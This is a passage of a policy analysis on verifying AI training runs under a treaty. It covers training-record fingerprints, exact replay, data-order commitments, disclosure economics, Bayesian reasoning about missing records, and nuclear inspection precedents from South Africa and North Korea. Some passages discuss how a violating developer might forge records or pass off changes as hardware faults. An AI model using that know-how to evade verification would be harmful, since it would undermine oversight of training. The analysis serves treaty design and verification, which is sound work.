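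Liu and Sharma's own system records every update. It multiplies the weights by a few fixed random directions, hashes the result and stores this fingerprint with hashes of the data and of the optimiser's state. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so training inserted between two updates causes a mismatch. They prove that a change to the weights that leaves the fingerprint intact must alter many weights at once. The system also replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. In tests, it almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. It lengthened the training of a model with two billion parameters by at most 19 per cent.

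The replay checks only a small random sample, so it would probably miss a single false update. The system also runs on the trainer's own machines. In the fast version, Liu and Sharma must assume the trainer can't forge or modify a protected program that signs the records. That assumption may be good enough for academic results on a public leaderboard, but a state with its own hackers and chip laboratories would probably attack that program first.

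### What exact replay changes

If the Prover fixes the order of every addition, a rerun gives the same weights to the last bit. The Verifier then needs no tolerance and can compare hashes, which are useless when runs drift. The comparison would reveal even alterations too small to distinguish from ordinary drift.

In 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much a fixed order slows training. They trained a Llama model with seven billion parameters on eight H100 chips, with and without a fixed order. With text sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), fixing the order lengthened a training step from 531.8 to 540.3 milliseconds, or 1.6 per cent. The slowdown was 3.9 per cent at 4,096 tokens and 8.2 per cent at 8,192. Most of it came from the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. Fixing the order in communication between the chips added almost no time.

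That result holds for one way of dividing the work among chips. Large runs usually also split individual layers across the chips in a server, which must then add up their partial results at every layer. For large messages, the standard software does not add these results in a fixed order, and the settings that force a fixed order cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a custom routine could remove most of the slowdown, but they have not built one.

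The broader objection is that a run replays exactly only if all the software behaves the same way each time, including the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler's automatic tuning, every custom routine and the whole data pipeline. Some operations have no version with a fixed order, vendors keep much of the code closed, and any update can break exactness without warning. A developer would have to freeze the entire stack or keep retesting it. Cankaya is more hopeful, arguing that the Prover would only have to avoid calculations whose result depends on which process finishes first, and record the details that determine the order of the sums. Replay could then work even on different hardware. Exact replay may therefore still be possible, but the record has to preserve the software as well as the data. Otherwise a library update may cause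 an honest run from two years ago to fail its check.

Chips also make rare errors that go unnoticed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would contain somewhere between 100 and 1,000. If 100 errors are spread evenly over a transcript of 1,000 segments and each changes the saved weights, a sample of 60 segments will contain about six mismatches, and an honest Prover will almost always fail an exact comparison. Checking single steps would help, because 60 steps chosen at random from a run of 100,000 would include an error only about 6 per cent of the time. However, this would require storing the weights after every step, which would take about 81 petabytes.

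Exact replay therefore replaces gradual drift with isolated mismatches that need explaining. A dishonest Prover could try to pass off its changes as hardware faults, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing the two as an unsolved problem. An agreement that presumed a violation after any mismatch would wrongly accuse most honest developers of large models.

### Committing to the data order in advance

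A record that replays perfectly may not be the only one that leads to the same weights, so Shavit has the Prover commit to its settings and its sequence of data before training. At that point the Prover doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when a chip will take a snapshot, so it can't tailor a false sequence to end at that snapshot. This argument fails if the Prover has secretly completed the run beforehand, so his design has the chip log the commitment.

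Choi and colleagues go further and take away the Prover's choice of starting weights. A public procedure turns the dataset into a seed, which determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one document changes both. When the Prover chooses its data, it can't yet know what the weights will be when each example is used, so it can't design examples to push them where it wants. Choi and colleagues argue that finding certified random starting weights that train to a given set of final weights may be infeasible, but they don't prove it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for adapting existing models. The developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the initial weights, and in the system's public mode a published seed and the step number determine which examples the program draws.

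Researchers often don't know at the start how a run should go. *SciCheck* cites work that searches for the training procedure itself, and concludes that a system for tracking provenance can't require researchers to fix the procedure in advance. Developers of large models may likewise drop a bad data source or change a setting partway through a run. A treaty could allow dated amendments, provided that the Prover commits to each one before the steps it affects. This would keep most of the benefit, since the Prover still couldn't change its declarations after the fact. But a Prover that amended its plan every day would regain some of the freedom the commitment was meant to remove.

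### When the model generates its own data

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme. Suppose a model learns to program by attempting exercises, and a test program rewards the attempts that work. The attempts at step 5,000 depend on the weights at step 5,000, so the Prover can't list them before the run. It can commit only to the exercises, the reward rule and the method for generating attempts.

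Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch an extension of this kind, in which the Prover also commits to the random seeds used to generate the attempts. To check a step, the Verifier regenerates the attempts from the saved weights and the committed seed, confirms that they match the stored ones, applies the reward rule and then checks the update. If a second model assigns the rewards, it needs its own training record. The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is right.

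Exact replay matters even more when a model generates text during training than it does in ordinary training. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes after that may then be different. A tolerance on the weights doesn't help to compare two unrelated pieces of text. If the model also searches the web or works with people during training, no seed will reproduce what it received from them, so the Prover has to log those inputs and the Verifier needs some independent reason to trust the log.

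How much the gap matters depends on the rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think initial training on existing data is still the largest single block of computation, so a limit on total FLOP could cover most of a run without closing the gap. But they also note that reinforcement learning contributes increasingly to leading models' abilities. One of Shavit's example rules would restrict models trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code, and a Verifier could not check such a rule with data commitments alone.

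### From eight chips to sixteen thousand

The experiments are tiny compared with the runs a treaty would cover. Liu and Sharma's largest model had about two billion parameters, and they measured its slowdown over 100 million tokens on two processors. Using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 30 million times less than training Llama 3.1 405B. The slowdown figures for exact replay come from a larger model, but it ran on only eight chips, while Llama used 16,384.

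Some of the findings should still hold for larger training runs. The odds of random sampling don't depend on model size. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, at least up to a billion parameters. Rounding works the same way on every chip of a given type, so a fixed order of addition should also give identical results in a large cluster, if the software can enforce that order everywhere.

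Other results are weak evidence about large runs. Hardware errors increase with the number of chip-hours, so a problem that occurs hundreds of times in a frontier run may never occur in a test on eight chips. Communication also takes up a different share of the time when thousands of chips work together. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues extrapolated their figure of 2 to 10 per cent overhead for a model with 405 billion parameters from the smaller test and from estimates of other sources of overhead.

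At a larger scale, the opponent would also be stronger. In all these studies, researchers tested their own checks against deviations they had chosen themselves. The original Proof-of-Learning scheme looked sound until other people tried to beat it, and a government hiding a forbidden run would have more money and time and could read the published defence.

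## Formal models: what may be inferred from a missing record

The checks described so far require a record. If a missing record carried no penalty, a developer that broke the rules would do best to keep none. Suppose a forbidden model is worth 100 to the state that trains it, the penalty for a proven violation is 300, and the model is eventually discovered. A state that hands over a true record loses 200 overall. If it keeps no record, and other evidence proves the violation only one time in ten, its expected penalty is 30 and it gains 70 on average. The basic case for the presumption is that it removes this incentive to keep no record.

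The calculation comes from a standard model of cheats who fear exposure. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) describe a party that will break a protocol's rules only if it doesn't expect to be caught. They think such behavior is common in business, politics and diplomacy. Their protocols guarantee a "deterrence factor" ε between 0 and 1. If a cheat's strategy would succeed with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p. The parties can raise ε by doing more work. In one protocol, the sender prepares several scrambled copies of a program, and the receiver opens all but one to check them. With three copies and light protection of the inputs, ε is 1/2. With ten copies and stronger protection, it is about 9/10.

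Aumann and Lindell leave it to the cheat to weigh the risk against the benefit. Cankaya summarises the idea as a condition under which cheating doesn't pay:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a state gains 100 by cheating and the penalty is 300, the chance of detection has to exceed one in three to deter it. If the state also lost the model when caught, the chance would only have to exceed one in four. Aumann and Lindell define a stronger kind of security in which a cheater who is caught doesn't keep the gain, and they remark that bank robbery is harder to deter if robbers who are caught keep the money. But weights are easy to copy, so the parties to a treaty can't count on taking the model away.

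The condition also assumes that compliant developers never face the penalty. If they face it with probability a, and violators face it with probability d, then complying carries an expected penalty too, and the condition becomes (d − a) × penalty > gain. With d at 40 per cent and a at 5 per cent, the left side is 105 and the rule barely deters violations. If a rises to 10 per cent, the left side falls to 90 and the rule fails. A presumption that often penalises honest developers is therefore a weaker deterrent as well as unfair.

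### When silence implies the worst

The economics paper *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) studies what buyers should conclude when a seller keeps quiet. Its example is a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. He therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number.

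In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom also intends the model to apply to a firm trying to persuade its regulator.

This reasoning would settle Daley's dispute over the model. A state whose run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce the record, because its rival would otherwise assume the run exceeded the limit. Only violators would have a reason to withhold it. The agreement wouldn't need to contain a presumption, since the rival would infer a violation from the missing record anyway.

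The result depends on strict conditions, though. The seller must have the information, buyers must know that he has it, and disclosure must be free and easy to check. Milgrom adds that the decision-maker must be able to detect withholding. The record-keeping duty in part (a) helps with the first condition by giving honest developers something to show, but it can't ensure that they still have it two years later.

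### When honest parties are silent too

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove this. A manager with bad news can therefore hide it by staying silent, because investors can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to report.

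The apple example shows how much cover this gives. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, and one seller in ten has no count and no way to prove that. Buyers can no longer treat a silent box as empty, because the boxes without a count hold 50 apples on average. When the price settles, sellers with fewer than about 24 apples stay silent and buyers pay for 24. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives the share of silent sellers who really had nothing to disclose as

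(1 − p) / (1 − p + pG)

where p is the chance that a seller has the information and G is the share of informed sellers who withhold it. Here p is 0.9 and G is 0.24, so about 32 per cent of the silent sellers are innocent. If only one seller in 100 lacks a count, those with fewer than about nine apples can still hide. An innocent gap rate of 1 per cent thus shelters the worst 9 per cent of the sellers who do have a count.

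Costly disclosure has a similar effect. Suppose every seller knows how many apples he has, but proving it costs as much as ten apples. Sellers with up to 20 apples now stay silent, and buyers pay them for the average, which is ten. A seller with 20 apples could prove it and get the price of 20, but after paying for the proof he would be no better off than if he had stayed silent. For an AI developer, disclosure might put trade secrets at risk or take months of engineers' time. A compliant developer may prefer to remain under suspicion if that would harm it less than disclosure, unless the agreement penalizes silence.

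The panel in Daley's dispute is in an even weaker position than the apple buyers, because it can check any record it receives but can't tell whether the state is holding back another. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, analyses an arbitrator who relies on the two sides' submissions to decide how much compensation a defendant owes. Since the arbitrator can't verify what each side knows, the argument that silence implies the worst has "no force".

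Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. In Dye's 2015 model, an investigator discovers withheld information with some probability, and the seller then pays the buyer damages proportional to the overpayment. Over a wide range of parameter values, higher damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers will pay a silent seller more because they expect some compensation if the seller is found to have hidden something, and this makes silence more attractive.

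This result holds only when qβ is below 1, that is, when the expected damages are smaller than the seller's gain from keeping quiet and the deterrence condition fails. It is a reason to avoid modest compensation payments between rival states, but not to avoid a penalty large enough to deter. Dye's investigator also never accuses a seller who had nothing to disclose, and a treaty Verifier could not guarantee that.

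### How much a gap proves

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a probability. Suppose the Verifier looks at 1,000 models, of which 10 break the rule. Ninety per cent of violators lack a full record, and so do 5 per cent of compliant developers. These rates are only for illustration. The Verifier would expect to find

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 violating models without a record
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 compliant models without a record

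so the share of violations among models without records is 9 / 58.5, or about 15 per cent. A missing record makes a violation much more likely than the original 1 per cent, but a panel that treated every gap as a violation would be wrong more than five times out of six.

If innocent gaps fall to 0.5 per cent, only about five compliant models lack a record, and the share of gaps that indicate violations rises to about 65 per cent. A gap makes a violation more likely than not only if the innocent rate is below about 0.9 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires a rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one honest developer in 2,000. Better backups and simpler record formats may therefore strengthen the presumption more than tougher legal wording would.

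Other evidence matters just as much. At the original rates, a gap is 18 times as common among violators as among compliant developers, so it multiplies the odds of a violation by 18. If satellite pictures and chip purchases already suggest a 25 per cent chance that a state broke the limit, a missing record raises this to about 86 per cent. The same gap at a small company that nobody suspects proves very little. If a presumption treats both cases alike, the Verifier has to disregard most of what it knows.

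### Innocent causes of gaps

An honest developer can lack a matching record for several reasons:

- **Storage failure or deletion.** Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes, and the developer has to keep them until the Verifier inspects them. Disks fail in that time, and staff delete files to save money. Some systems even plan for deletion. In *SciCheck*, the researcher keeps the segments that the random draw selects for checking and deletes the others, so the archive is incomplete by design.
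- **Numerical mismatch.** The files survive, but a rerun gives different weights, perhaps because the developer didn't log a software version or how it divided the work among chips.
- **Merged models.** A developer can average the weights of two trained models and get a third that works well. No training run ever ended in those weights, so no transcript will match them, even if both original runs have perfect records.
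- **Models obtained from someone else.** A company that downloads a model and trains it further can document only its own part. The original developer may be in a country outside the agreement, or may have gone out of business.

An agreement could deal with merged models by accepting the records of both original models and the recipe for combining them. It could also let a company register a downloaded model's hash, source and date before training it further. Registration would show that the company hadn't hidden a training run of its own, although the model's earlier history would remain unknown.

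If a developer loses files in a storage failure, it matters whether it had committed to them during the run. A root published then shows that some set of files existed, while without one the Verifier has only the developer's word. But a violator could publish the root of meaningless files and later report a broken disk. *SciCheck* draws segments at random soon after each commitment. If the Verifier secured those segments as soon as they were drawn, a later disk failure would destroy much less of the evidence.

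### Error or evasion

Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling a malfunction from cheating. If a state knows that it can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, the threat of detection deters it much less. But if the Verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

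Cankaya wants trials to learn about false alarms, and also wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that requires more and more disclosure until it establishes either a technical error or malice. The draft doesn't work out the procedure, because what counts as an investigation is partly a political question. The draft's rule that a missing file fails the challenge is hard to justify for a single lost checkpoint, which may be as innocent as a rounding error.

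Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a rate of deliberate faults in the audit machines above which they become suspicious. The same idea could apply to missing records. If honest developers lose one file in 100, and losses are independent, a sample of 100 files will have five or more missing only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Five missing files would therefore need an explanation even if each loss looked harmless. An allowance for missing records of whole training runs would be dangerous, because a violator would use it to hide the forbidden run, so every missing record of a large run should require an explanation.

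It also helps if the Verifier can convince others that cheating occurred. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's model so that an honest party who detects cheating receives a certificate to show a judge, and a dishonest party can't forge one to frame someone. The paper suggests that even a low chance of detection would then deter cheating, because public exposure is much worse than private discovery. A false entry under a signed hash could provide such evidence, but a missing file does not, because the Prover can claim to have delivered it and the Verifier can claim it never arrived. To settle that dispute, a neutral witness would have to record the exchange.

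### From explanation to sanction

Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response, which an agreement could apply to missing records. The developer would first have to explain the gap, which it could do with repair logs or a supplier's records. The Verifier could then inspect chips, backups and power data. If the gap remained unexplained, the panel could draw an adverse inference, meaning that it would count the gap against the developer when weighing all the evidence. The last step would be a sanction.

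The order matters because each step removes some innocent developers before the next. In the Bayesian example, 58.5 models lack records. Suppose that 80 per cent of the compliant developers can give a convincing explanation, and so can 20 per cent of the violators. Inspection then clears 90 per cent of the remaining compliant developers and mistakenly clears 10 per cent of the remaining violators.

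| Stage | Compliant models | Violating models | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 49.5 | 9.0 | 15% |
| Still unexplained | 9.9 | 7.2 | 42% |
| Not cleared by inspection | 1.0 | 6.5 | 87% |

An automatic sanction would penalize about 50 compliant developers to catch nine violators. A sanction after inspection would penalize one compliant developer and catch six or seven violators. An adverse inference is reasonable after inspection, but it would usually be wrong if drawn as soon as the gap was discovered.

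Under the milder procedure, a violator without a record faces the sanction 72 per cent of the time instead of always, so the penalty has to be about 40 per cent larger to deter equally well. A larger penalty may be easy to arrange for a company, which a regulator can fine, but it is harder for a powerful state, whose rivals may have no larger penalty they are willing to impose.

### The incentive to forge

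Under this procedure, the violator from the start of the section no longer gains by keeping no record. Its expected penalty is 0.72 × 300 = 216, which leaves it 116 worse off. If it forges a record instead and the checks catch 60 per cent of forgeries, it ends up 80 worse off, which is better than having no record but worse than obeying the rule. If the checks catch only 20 per cent, it gains 40, minus the cost of the forgery, and may go ahead with the violation. The presumption therefore deters violations only if the checks are also likely to catch false records, and the experiments described earlier leave that open for large runs.

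Network taps also push a cheat toward forging records. Cankaya points out that the cheat would have to keep the Verifier's equipment producing plausible outputs, because if it were switched off, the Verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped arriving. This helps the Verifier, since a fabricated history that fails a check is much harder to blame on a broken disk than a missing file is.

Once violators forge records, a missing record is weaker evidence of a violation. Suppose the presumption works so well that only 20 per cent of violators lack a record, while 5 per cent of innocent developers still do. Only two of about 52 models without records would then be violations, or 4 per cent. Even if the threat of a penalty led honest developers to cut their rate of missing records to 0.5 per cent, violations would make up only 29 per cent of the models without records. Drafters would have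 to defend the presumption mainly by its effect on behaviour, because most of the developers it caught would be innocent.

Some of those innocent developers would also be tempted to forge. A company that lost its checkpoints and expected a severe sanction might reconstruct them and present the result as the original. If the reconstruction then failed a check, the company would look guilty. An agreement could reduce the temptation by treating a loss leniently if the developer reports it promptly, before anyone asks for the files. Shavit proposes something similar for the chip register. Owners would report damaged or resold chips, and the Verifier could investigate if a large number were lost or destroyed.

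## Arms-control cases: nuclear baseline declarations and the reconstruction of past production

The rates in those calculations were invented, but nuclear inspectors have dealt with incomplete records in practice. When a state first accepts inspections, it has to account for material it may have been producing in secret for years, and the inspectors have to decide whether it has left anything out.

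### The first declaration

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and sends it an initial report. This baseline declaration lists the country's nuclear material on a given date and the places that hold it. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to check that the inventory is correct.

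To check that it is complete, they also have to look into the past. The material on hand should equal

produced + imported − used − exported − lost

and a hidden stock will show up only if they can estimate these amounts for themselves. The state may no longer have the evidence. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years.

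In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) describes how inspectors would begin by requesting each plant's original operating records and comparing them with one another and with records of uranium mining, fuel purchases and electricity use. People who knew a plant well could still invent a consistent false history. For example, a state could hide some plutonium by claiming that the reactor had reached its present condition without ever being refuelled. Examining the plant's design would not expose the lie, because the same plant could have operated in many different ways. Fetter therefore looked for physical evidence of how operators had used it.

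### A reactor's past in its graphite

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons, particles that fly out when other uranium atoms split. Some neutrons hit the permanent parts of the reactor instead. In the most common type of plutonium reactor, these include a large graphite core with traces of other elements, such as nickel. An atom of nickel-58 that absorbs a neutron becomes nickel-59, which has a half-life of 75,000 years, so hardly any of it decays during the reactor's working life. At low exposures, the amount is

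N = N₀ × σ × Φ

where N₀ is the original number of nickel-58 atoms, σ is a known constant for how readily they absorb neutrons, and Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. For nickel-58, σ is 4.6 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. If a laboratory finds 4.6 atoms of nickel-59 for every 10,000 of nickel-58, then Φ is about 10²⁰. Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points and use a computer model of the core to work out how much plutonium the reactor had made in its lifetime.

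Laboratories can measure the concentrations to within a few per cent. Fetter puts the error in the plutonium estimate higher, at about 10 per cent, because inspectors would also be unsure about the operating record, the reactor's design and the model. The method is therefore only partly independent of the records it is meant to check.

A 10 per cent error represents more plutonium in a larger programme. A reactor with a heat output of 2,000 megawatts that ran at half capacity for 40 years would have made 14.6 tonnes of plutonium, at Fetter's rate of about one gram per megawatt-day. The error would be about 1,460 kilograms. The IAEA's standard figure is 8 kilograms per weapon (Congressional Research Service, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, 2013), so this is equivalent to about 180 weapons. North Korea's small reactor can make about 6 kilograms a year. After ten years at that rate, it would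 have made 60 kilograms, and the error would be 6 kilograms, less than one weapon.

Inspectors also cannot tell from the neutron count what the neutrons produced. Operators can use them to make tritium, another weapons material, and inspectors can then confirm only that the declared amounts of both products are consistent with the total neutron count.

Fetter proposes examining the waste from uranium enrichment. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 and leave behind depleted uranium, known as tails. A tonne of typical tails could come from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel, but the ratio of uranium-235 to the rarer uranium-234 is 10 to 12 per cent higher in tails from weapons-grade production. The uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors must also know what went into the plant.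 A state could hide the tails, but they are bulky. The United States would have had to hide 100,000 tons of them to conceal a tenth of its highly enriched uranium production.

### South Africa: open access and patchy records

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and the country submitted its inventory six weeks later. Its pilot enrichment plant had made highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989, and inspectors had to determine whether the inventory included all of it. South Africa first offered them only that plant's operating records. When they asked for more, it added the accounts of both its enrichment plants, the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980 and a history of imports, but would not name its suppliers. Many records from as far back as the mid-1970s had survived.

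The inspectors compared the uranium-235 that had gone into each plant with that in the product and the tails, and neither plant's figures balanced. There was an innocent explanation, since managers had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the tails, which were worth little. The pilot plant's electricity use, running times and transfer records were all consistent with its declared output. In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

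Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then given them up. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes six finished devices and a uranium core for a seventh. South Africa had melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the civilian atomic energy corporation ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The inventory could therefore have been complete without containing any sign of a weapons programme. In 1992 the inspectors had visited the desert site where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests. They saw a corrugated metal building with a concrete ramp, took samples and found no evidence of testing, and their report doesn't mention the shafts.

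An AI baseline could have the same limitation. Even a truthful list of every model and chip a state has when an agreement begins would not show which models it had trained and deleted beforehand.

The inspectors kept working on the pilot plant's figures, going through many thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. The discrepancy became small enough for them to call the figures consistent, though neither IAEA report gives the discrepancy in kilograms. In September 1993, the inspectors had still not resolved the discrepancy at the other plant, which made only low enriched uranium.

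South Africa finished destroying documents on its weapons programme the day before the announcement, and it had never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme used. An agreement with a presumption like part (b) could have counted both gaps against South Africa. The IAEA instead compared the surviving records of highly enriched uranium at both ends of each transfer, matched the numbers on weapon parts with the build logs, interviewed staff and visited every site it asked to see. It found no sign that substantial amounts of natural or depleted uranium were missing. It even advised South Africa to destroy the remaining sensitive drawings and, three months later, the archive.

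The IAEA could accept these gaps because it had open access and the records of the most dangerous material had survived. An AI agreement could also distinguish between minor and serious gaps. Losing a log of failed experiments on small models would have little effect on judging whether a developer complied with a limit on computation, but if the record of the largest run were lost, compliance would remain uncertain.

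### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

In its initial report, submitted in May 1992, North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Separating plutonium, known as reprocessing, involves dissolving used fuel in acid and leaves radioactive waste. The make-up of both the plutonium and the waste depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so samples from the same operation should match.

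In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared North Korea's plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". The waste indicated that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, and the plutonium indicated that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing operations instead of one, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

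To find out, the inspectors needed samples of the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed two likely storage sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. At one, landscaping hid the lower floor of a building. At the other, somebody had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees. North Korea said both sites were military and refused to allow sampling. In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, its first such request for an undeclared site. A month later North Korea announced it would leave the treaty.

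The IAEA's board then made two findings, set out in the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). It found that North Korea was in non-compliance because it had denied access to information and sites, and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. The board did not find that any material had gone into weapons, or presume so from North Korea's refusal to cooperate. It didn't need to, because the safeguards agreement also allowed it to report to the Security Council that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted.

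An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule. If a developer had no record for a large model, the Verifier could declare that it was unable to verify compliance, and the agreement could attach consequences to that finding, such as more inspections or a halt to further training. The Verifier would not have to call a developer a violator for losing its records in a disk failure. But the finding would not supply the missing evidence. About a decade after the first declaration, the IAEA still could not verify it.

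Physical evidence was also disappearing. When North Korea unloaded its reactor in 1994, the IAEA wanted to set aside selected fuel rods to reconstruct the reactor's history. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that this chance would be gone "within days".

In May 2008, during talks on ending its nuclear programme, North Korea gave a US delegation its operating records for the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The US State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008) counts about 18,000 pages. The Washington Times (2008) gives 18,822 and quotes the US envoy's first impression that the records "appear to be a complete set". They included daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation* (2008).

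The Congressional Research Service, drawing on press reports, says the records covered three reprocessing operations. If two of those were the ones North Korea was thought to have carried out after 2002, that left only one before the 1992 declaration, a count the samples had already contradicted.

North Korea's formal declaration in June reportedly gave a total of 37 kilograms of separated plutonium. Nobody outside the country could check this figure, and outside estimates ranged from 30 to 50 kilograms. It is also unclear what the 37 kilograms included. The nuclear analyst David Albright, whom Webb quoted in Global Security Newswire that October, reached about 38 kilograms only by counting 6 to 7 kilograms still in the reactor's fuel.

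Albright also pointed out that North Korea had never replaced the reactor's graphite. With an error of 10 per cent, graphite samples could have distinguished production of 37 kilograms of plutonium from 50, but not from 40. Inspectors would also have needed samples of the waste and access to the processing equipment, where some plutonium gets stuck. North Korea said it had never agreed to sampling, and in April 2009 it expelled the monitors.

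US officials also reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages themselves, although the records concerned plutonium. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme at the time but acknowledged one the following year.

North Korea's production has continued without a verified baseline. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 the IAEA's head described a rapid increase in operations at the Yongbyon reactor and an arsenal estimated at a few dozen warheads.

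### How much two cases can prove

South Africa and North Korea are extreme cases. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted the inspectors to believe it, while North Korea blocked the tests that might have cleared up the discrepancies. Both were small producers, for which an error of 10 per cent is tolerable. The cases show that samples can discredit a declaration without revealing how much material is missing, and that inspectors with wide access can miss a past weapons programme. They can't be used to estimate how often inspectors overlook an incomplete declaration, because a state that hides its material successfully never becomes a known case.

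Broader surveys only partly make up for this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used system for each of three types of nuclear agreement, although weaker predecessors had significant ones. It bases its "qualified optimism" about agreements on AI on this record, which would not include undetected failures. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Their figures show, for example, that two-party treaties almost always rely on the parties' own inspectors, but not how often those inspectors were right.

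Past cases also cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the rival figures proposed in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, rather than technical findings about what instruments could detect.

### How evidence from a training run differs

A reactor leaves traces that are hard to remove. Operators can't take the nickel-59 out of the graphite, and replacing the core would be a large project that would raise suspicion. A developer can delete a checkpoint in seconds, and anyone can copy a model's weights perfectly or change them with a little more training. Nothing in the weights builds up in proportion to the total amount of training, as nickel-59 does with a reactor's total production. If something did, even a crude measurement would settle Daley's dispute, because the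 two accounts of the run differ almost fourfold.

The nearest physical equivalents are electricity meters, cooling systems and staff memories, all of which are outside the model. Electricity records helped in South Africa, and Baker and colleagues suggest both power sensors and staff interviews for AI. But such evidence is better for confirming a whole programme than for finding one run within it. In Shavit's example, the forbidden half of the run would account for only about 0.3 per cent of the electricity used by the Prover's chips. An error of 10 per cent would be many times larger than that and would hide it, just as the same error would hide 180 weapons' worth of plutonium in a large programme.

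Nuclear material also has mass, and an enrichment plant can't destroy uranium-235, so whatever went in must be in the product, the tails, the pipes or somewhere else. When South Africa's figures failed to balance, the inspectors could still analyse the leftover material. Computing time leaves no material to measure afterwards, whether a chip trained a forbidden model or stood idle. Accounting for model weights doesn't solve this problem, because someone can steal or hide a copy of a model without removing the original, whereas diverting plutonium reduces the amount in the store.

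Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is harder to inspect because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. The contrast is fair for chemical weapons but weaker for nuclear technology, because an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and neutrons can make plutonium or tritium. Similarly, a log of total computation would not show how much went into training and how much into answering users' questions.

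AI inspectors could be better placed than nuclear inspectors to detect altered records. Fetter noted that experts can date old paper records from their fibres and ink, but that a state could alter computer files "easily and without detection". Publishing a hash of a file when it is created makes later changes detectable. If North Korea had published a hash of its logbooks every month from 1986, the delegation in 2008 could have ruled out later rewriting, though it would still have needed plutonium samples to test whether the original entries were accurate. Records of models trained before an agreement could also have been rewritten, unless the developers happened to publish hashes at the time.

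The other advantage is that a Verifier can rerun part of a training run. Inspectors cannot repeat a reactor's past operation, so they rely on a model with an error of about 10 per cent. A training segment with a good record can, under the right conditions, be rerun to produce the same weights bit for bit. This makes records far more valuable in AI than in nuclear inspections, and their loss harder to make up for. Inspectors in South Africa could examine the nuclear material when papers were missing, but AI inspectors would have much less other evidence to examine. That strengthens the case for requiring records, but it also makes it harder for an honest developer who has lost them to rebut a presumption.

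### Committing to a declaration before revealing it

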